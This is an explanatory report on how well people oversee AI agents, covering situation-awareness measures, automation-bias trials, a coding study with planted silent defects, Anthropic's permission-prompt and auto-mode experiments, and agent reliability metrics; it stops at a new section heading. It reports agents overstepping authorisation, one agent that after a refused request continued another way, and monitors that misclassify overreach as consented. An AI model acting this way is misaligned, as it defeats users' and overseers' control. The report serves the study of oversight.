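A score for operator understanding is useful only if people who score higher also catch more errors. Researchers have measured what people know, feel and do while checking a machine's work, and compared some of these measures with the errors those people catch. People's confidence is one of the worst predictors of the errors they catch.

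### How researchers measure understanding

Psychologists who study pilots, nurses and drivers use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of an unfolding situation. Endsley's influential definition gives it three levels: perceiving information, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. The shop's developer perceives that a database connection is open, comprehends that it leads to the live database, and projects that the next command will delete four thousand records. Critics say the term is just a label for various mental processes, and researchers have not agreed on a definition to measure against.

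*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the best evidence of these tools. An experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, asks the participant about the situation, and compares the answers with those of experts who know the situation fully. The quiz proposed for operators of AI agents works the same way.

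One analysis found that SAGAT detected a difference predicted by theory, such as one between experts and novices, in 85.5% of 152 studies and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Its questions therefore seem to measure something real. The evidence that people with higher scores also perform better is less certain. One review found that SAGAT predicted performance well, but another found that it did not in sport, perhaps because physical ability matters so much there.

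Freezing the task is impractical in most real work. With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers instead ask people one question at a time while they keep working, and record how long they take to answer. People can look up the answer on their screens or put off the question until they are less busy. SPAM detected predicted differences in only 64% of studies, and in six of 15 studies it harmed performance or increased workload.

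Self-ratings, in which people rate how aware they were of the situation after a task, are much easier to collect. But most studies found no significant correlation between the most popular rating scale and SAGAT. Moens and colleagues report that such ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness, and that people who have just succeeded may rate themselves too highly. On workload scales, such as NASA's Task Load Index, people rate how demanding a task was. These ratings can show that an operator is overloaded, but not whether she knows which database the agent is using.

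Other measures don't require asking questions. Behaviour logs record what a person opens, types and tests. Eye trackers record where she looks. This captures perception at most, since the developer can look at the name "customers-main" without realising that it is the live database. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant correlation. Heart rate and brain activity are hard to interpret because they also change with workload and stress.

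### Knowing that a system can be wrong

An experiment from the 1990s shows that people can know a system is fallible and still follow its mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

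The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. The aid was still useful overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

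Afterwards, every student who had the aid remembered that the gauges were accurate, so all of them would have passed a quiz on it. A workload scale would not have revealed the problem either, because both groups found the task equally difficult and reported equal effort.

Students' estimates of the aid's reliability predicted their errors. About 94% of the aid's recommendations were correct, but the students' average estimate was 82%. Those who thought the aid gave more bad recommendations followed fewer of the bad ones, with a correlation of −0.44. On this pattern, a student who knew the true figure would tend to make more errors than one who badly underestimated the aid, so a quiz that rewarded accurate estimates would give the more error-prone student the higher score. But the students gave their estimates after the task, so those who had noticed more bad recommendations may have given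 lower estimates simply because they remembered more of them.

In a second experiment, Skitka found that neither a co-pilot nor the word "Verify" next to each recommendation made a significant difference. Training reduced the number of bad recommendations that students followed, but not the number of events they missed.

Training in AI did not fully protect doctors from automation bias in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians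 consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. But an employer can't treat a certificate in AI literacy as proof that its holder will catch errors.

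### Skill at the task and suspicion of the machine

Skill at the underlying task offers more protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%, so even the most experienced group got most images wrong.

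The kind of error also affects whether people catch it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of simple copying errors, such as two confused digits. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

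A week before the task, 1,230 of these people completed a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. Because the survey came first, this is firmer evidence of prediction than the estimates of Skitka's students. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so being readier to reject any figure would by itself have improved accuracy. In work where errors are rare, such as approving a coding agent's routine commands, the same readiness would mostly block sound actions.

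People don't always defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Results from aviation and medicine may therefore not apply to people who oversee AI agents.

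### The silent-defect experiment

*Looks Fine to Me*, from October 2026, describes a more direct test. The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked an agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault.

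Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail in another, and introduced a silent defect, a planted fault that passed those checks, in the third. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first round, the researchers showed them their results.

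In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges and refunds, but the code with the silent defect ignored the refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero. Running the example that came with the task might not reveal the defect.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The table compares tasks where they resolved the defect with tasks where they did not.

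| Measure | Defect resolved | Defect not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the solution, first round (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the solution, second round (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Participants' confidence gave little warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The hardest defect was in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes into one. Only one of 12 participants resolved it, yet the 12 rated their confidence at 4.08 on average.

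Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person across tasks. The sixteen participants who resolved only one of the two silent defects rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than those who rated themselves lower. An employer could use such ratings to see that a developer was less careful than usual one week, but not to choose between her and a colleague.

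Time on the task has a similar limitation. Participants took nearly twice as long when they resolved a defect, but they probably spent some of that time repairing the code, so the extra time may partly be a result of noticing the fault. They also spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task (an average of 8.7 minutes against 6.1) but resolved fewer of its defects (8% against 75%). Beck and colleagues also found no simple correlation between time and accuracy. After they adjusted for other factors, they found that people who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

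When participants paused typing, they may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement made no difference, so a log that measures only activity would not capture this.

The link between gaze and success was inconsistent. Overall, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they resolved the defect, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 participants with one success and one failure. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not differ reliably between success and failure, or between correct and faulty code. The researchers averaged these measures over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction.

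Python skill predicted how many silent defects people resolved. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. With only 36 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant. The correlation for Python skill was 0.34, just above that threshold, and the study could have missed a modest effect of experience with agents.

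Still, the result fits the mammogram experiment and counts against a definition of operator understanding that covers only the agent. The shop's developer may need to know databases at least as well as she knows her agent. But people can use agents often without understanding them, and the researchers did not test whether participants knew what this agent tended to get wrong.

### Checks that could not expose the fault

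The researchers also reconstructed how each participant checked the code. The table shows how many reached each step on the tasks with silent defects.

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
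| Resolved it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

An audit that checked only whether people had reviewed the code would have passed more than nine in ten of them. Successes differed from failures mostly in whether the review could have exposed the defect. Over both rounds, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases and resolved it in 26 of them (74%). In the other 36 cases, they resolved only two. In five cases, participants had the right evidence on the screen but failed to see what it meant.

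This is by far the strongest predictor in the experiment, but an employer could use it only with planted faults, because someone has to know what the defect is to judge whether a test could have revealed it. The employer then also knows whether the developer caught the defect, so the log is mainly useful for explaining why she didn't.

Participants did not check more often in the second round, but more of them recognised the defect. They may have learned from their results, become more practised or grown suspicious. One participant said the first results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so it can't separate these explanations. The definition of effective oversight also counts only faults, so it gives no credit for leaving sound code alone.

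Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The difference just reached statistical significance, and the 11 tasks came from only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the effect is real, a developer tested soon after a visible failure would look more vigilant than she normally is.

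### A clearer display and more confidence in wrong answers

Operators might catch more errors if agents' records were easier to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of this idea. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

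In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. They might well have passed a quiz about the agent's plan, because the plan had reassured them.

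For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is

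*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>original</sub>) / *s*.

Here the *M* terms are the averages with each display, *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate effects. For example, participants who recognised a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the original display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference was −41/62, or about −0.67, and multiplying by *J* makes it −0.65. If the times follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen time with the new display has about a 68% chance of being shorter than one with the original. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

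| Outcome | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when recognising an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when recognising an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

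The study was small, so the confidence intervals are wide. The data are compatible with no gain in speed, and the interval for the rise in confidence when people missed an error only just excludes zero.

The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers. Participants rejected two of these with the original display and none with the new one. They could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

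With the new display, participants were on average more confident about the errors they missed than about those they recognised, possibly because the display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite reaction in language models acting as overseers: a confident account of the agent's checks made them reject more. A company therefore can't assume that a display suited to an AI overseer will also suit a human one.

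### Which measures an employer could use

Of the things an employer can measure before a fault occurs, skill at the underlying task has the best support as a predictor of who catches errors. It predicted this in both the mammogram and the coding experiments, though neither was large. Scepticism about AI also predicted fewer missed errors in the much larger study by Beck and colleagues, but it comes with more false alarms. Confidence predicted little in either study of AI agents, so an employer should give almost no weight to the developer's assurance that she has checked the code. The time she takes and her ratings of her own thoroughness are useful mainly when they differ from her usual pattern. The evidence gives no reason to rely on gaze, heart rate or experience with agents.

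None of these experiments used the measure that best fits the three-part proposal, which is to pause the agent's run and quiz the operator on its state and next actions. A company could test this measure by quizzing developers on some days, planting faults on others, and comparing the two scores. If the correlation were as strong as the one for Python skill, the company would need about 65 developers for an 80% chance of detecting it. The silent-defect experiment also suggests that asking what input would show that the agent's code is wrong is better than asking whether its plan makes sense.

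## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve each one?

Most experiments so far asked people to check finished work, such as code or a diagnosis. But the shop's developer usually has to answer a permission prompt in the middle of other work, perhaps for the fiftieth time that day. When Anthropic tested more than a thousand people on such decisions, the participants stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

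### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve its commands. Under the new default, called auto mode, a language model reviews them instead and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind that change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

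| | Dangerous commands stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode, given the same commands | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. They also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length.

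The study had so many testers that chance adds little uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 12% to 16%. The study's design adds more. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The inserted command may also have had little to do with the task, which would have helped auto mode because it compares each action with what the user asked for.

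The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, part of the fall could be due to who was still being tested. The published account doesn't state whether the command's position in the session was random.

It also doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of sound commands they refused, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity, *d′*. If that rate was 0.4%, their *d′* was about 1.6, and they would be fairly good judges who were very reluctant to refuse. If it was 3%, their *d′* was about 0.8, and if it was 13.6%, their *d′* was 0, no better than chance.

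Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for an earlier version of the automated check. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

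Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared auto mode with how people ordinarily respond to approval prompts, not with careful review. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts don't make people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

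### A test that counted false alarms

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that recorded both kinds of mistake. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

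The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. These rates imply that they distinguished the two kinds of action fairly well (*d′* of about 1.8) but leaned towards approval (*c* of about 0.7).

Several differences could explain why they caught so much more than Anthropic's testers:

- Seven of the 18 actions were faulty, compared with one in a whole session.
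- Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.
- Participants had nothing else to do, and the whole study took about 11 minutes.

The faults were also milder, and some participants may have welcomed them. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven approved the public post. The call could be a missed fault or a helpful extra, depending on what the user wanted.

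For another group, a model automatically approved eight of the necessary actions, which left ten prompts. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so cutting the number of prompts by almost half had no visible benefit. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a working day with hundreds.

A third group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about unrequested actions, they approved 133 of 199. They blocked only about 40% overall, yet felt no less in control than the other groups. Yan could not establish why they approved so much, but people who have set rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk.

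### How developers decide, and when they stop reading

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, and on a survey of 107 others. Just under half of the survey respondents said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Some check only one detail, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

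They also check some types of request more closely than others. About three quarters take more care when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when the request is unexpected. These rules of thumb save time, but they depend on the prompt showing what the action will do. The shop's developer would probably stop at a command containing the word "delete", but she might approve a script called "clean-up" that deletes the same records.

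*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found 31 involving prompts that showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script, which looked routine but could have contained any code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products likewise show only the raw command, on a single line. Reading such a prompt more carefully would not help much. The command shown to Anthropic's testers, by contrast, was clearly dangerous, and most of them approved it anyway.

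People stop reading approval requests for several reasons. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests all looked alike, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third interviewee had three hours to deliver a piece of work, so they read nothing and just tested the result. Some people are less careful because the agent runs in a sandbox, which is sensible as long as the agent can't get out of it.

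Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. In an experiment, a refusal counts as a catch, but at the shop, an agent that is refused permission to delete the records with one command may find another command that doesn't need permission.

A larger survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Of those surveyed, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's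 code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that telling developers about past incidents would fix the problem, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. Developers who inspected code changes line by line looked more closely at four types of action, including destructive commands.

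Both surveys rely on self-reports. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, although the two figures come from different groups of people. Approving a command "without close review" can also be a sensible decision when the command is familiar and harmless.

### Fatigue or earned trust

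Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. It is easy to confuse with earned trust, because a person who has seen an agent do good work for months has reason to approve more of its actions.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate the two using 2025 records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The reviewers were judging finished code, not permission prompts. They approved 30.1% of it in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

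Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The reviewers may have learned that the agents were reliable, they may have had too much work, or they may have approved out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, partly because comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first and latest reviews, and because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers comment mostly when they want something changed, so better code would lead to fewer comments as well as more approvals. The study didn't measure code quality, so its records can't show which explanation is right.

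Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of fatigue, because the dangerous commands did not become safer as the session went on. But the lower catch rate could have either of two causes. After fifty harmless prompts, testers might still notice danger but need stronger evidence before refusing, or they might no longer take in the prompt's content.

The missing false-alarm rates would help tell these apart. Suppose testers refused 3% of sound commands early in a session. If they only became more reluctant to refuse, that share would have dropped to about 0.5% by the time they were catching 5% of dangerous commands. If the share instead stayed at 3%, their *d′* would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. In that case, fewer prompts or shorter sessions would probably help more than reminding testers of the damage a bad command can do.

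### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users may stop using approval prompts because they prefer to supervise by interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

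Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the terms used earlier, these users move from in the loop to on the loop. The news site The Decoder is more sceptical, stressing in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The figures are consistent with a change of strategy, but they don't show that the new strategy catches dangerous actions. Developers often interrupt for other reasons. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which give them more to correct. Interrupting in time is also hard, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

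The number of interventions can also fall for good reasons. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, all from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

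These percentages describe only flagged sessions. To see why that matters, suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind and the safety systems flagged four times as many in auto mode. The session counts in this table are invented, but the shares of flagged sessions match the published ones.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
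| Flagged sessions with severe unrequested harm | 63 | 96 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.096% |

In this example, auto mode looks safer among flagged sessions, even though severe harm is more common in auto mode overall. That could happen if the systems also flagged many sessions in which auto mode blocked a dangerous attempt, since those would add to the flagged total without adding harm. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

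The users may differ too. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced, had better backups or worked on less sensitive projects. Or they may have attempted more ambitious tasks, which would bias the comparison against auto mode. In the sessions with manual approval, users may not have seen every harmful command, because many had set rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support to it.

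### What an approval rate measures

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The experiment makes that plausible, but the approval rate by itself is weak evidence. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*].

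Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse 3% of safe commands. They would approve 97.0% of all commands if they missed every dangerous one, and 96.9% if they caught every one. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only the dangerous commands, would approve 99.9%. When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate therefore depends mainly on how often people refuse safe commands, and is almost no use for estimating what share of dangerous ones they catch.

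The rate also depends on what the agent proposes and when it asks for approval. Anthropic earlier reported that users accept 93% of prompts. Since then, users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the mix of commands that trigger a prompt may have changed.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a raw command, and it comes at a point where changing course takes little work. But people often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure how much more attention people pay to plans, and someone who rejects many plans may still approve a disastrous command.

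An approval isn't reliable evidence of what a person wants. Before the simulated day, some of Yan's participants had said that the agent should never take certain actions. When it later asked them about 56 such actions, they approved 24. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against permission systems that treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because a tired user's approvals could lead such a system to stop asking.

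The shop's developer can't use her approval rate in place of a test with planted faults unless she approved every action, which would mean she caught nothing.

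## Can an agent's behaviour be predicted well enough to supervise it?

In Anthropic's experiment, people who had to answer one permission prompt after another approved most of the dangerous commands. The shop's developer might do better if she focused on the runs most likely to go wrong, but she needs a way to identify them. Researchers can now estimate fairly well how often an agent will fail on a known set of tasks, but it is much harder to predict which task it will fail or what it will do next.

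### The Princeton framework

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper applies a principle from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't judge a system by its average performance alone.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
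|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task go the same way | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance; severity of harm |

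Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters.

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of *T* tasks several times and records *p*<sub>t</sub>, the share of runs of task *t* that succeed. The score is

*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*<sub>t</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

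Suppose the developer runs the clean-up five times on fresh copies of the database, and it succeeds four times. The score for that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36. Five successes would score 1, but so would five failures, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree.

Measuring consistency is useful because two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can differ in how predictable their failures are. If an agent always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, its consistency is 1, and the developer can learn which tasks to do herself. If it has a 60% chance of success on every task, its long-run consistency is only 0.04, and she can't learn from experience which runs will fail.

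The metric has needed one correction. The original formula gave 0 to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Four readers pointed this out, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. The corrected formula still gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. A task that an agent completes exactly half the time should score 0, but such tasks average 0.2 with five runs, because five runs can't split evenly and occasionally all agree by chance.

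The other consistency metrics compare how the agent reached its result in different runs of the same task. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's. Resource consistency falls as the cost, time or number of calls varies more between runs. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is about 0.61.

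Robustness is the ratio of an agent's success rate under changed conditions to its normal success rate. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% when the tester rewords the instructions, its robustness score for reworded instructions is 60/80, or 0.75.

### Calibration and discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues define predictability by the agent's own confidence. After each task, they ask the agent to rate its confidence, from 0 to 100, that its answer or solution is correct.

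**Calibration** measures whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The tester sorts the results into groups, or bins, with similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of successes:

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |*y*<sub>b</sub> − *c*<sub>b</sub>|.

Here *N* is the number of results, *n*<sub>b</sub> the number in bin *b*, *y*<sub>b</sub> the share of these that succeeded and *c*<sub>b</sub> their average confidence. A score of 0.89 means confidence and success rate differ by 11 percentage points on average.

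**Discrimination** measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The tester pairs every success with every failure and counts the pairs in which the success has the higher confidence:

discrimination = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence) / (all pairs).

By the usual convention, a tie counts as half a pair. Perfect discrimination scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

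An agent that always states 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the same confidence to the tasks it completes and the tasks it fails, so its discrimination is 0.5. The developer can expect about 20 of her next 100 tasks to fail, but she can't tell from the stated confidence which ones.

The **Brier score** combines the two qualities. With *c*<sub>i</sub> as the confidence on task *i* and *y*<sub>i</sub> as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

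Brier score = 1 − (1/*T*) × Σ (*c*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

This version subtracts the error from 1, so higher is better. The agent that always says 80% has an error of 0.04 on each success and 0.64 on each failure. Its score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 0.84, which is fairly high even though the agent never indicates which tasks it is more likely to fail.

For an operator who can't check everything, discrimination matters most, meaning that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. If an agent is overconfident by the same amount every time, she can subtract that amount. But if it is equally confident either way, she can't use its confidence to decide what to check, however she adjusts it.

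The next table shows how far discrimination could reduce the checking she does across 100 tasks, 20 of which are failures. It assumes that the agent's confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures, as in signal detection theory. A discrimination of 0.72 then corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.8.

| Discrimination | Failures among the 20 least confident results | Results she must check to find 18 of the 20 failures |
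|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 90 |
| 0.72 | 8 | 72 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 30 |

### What tests of 15 models found

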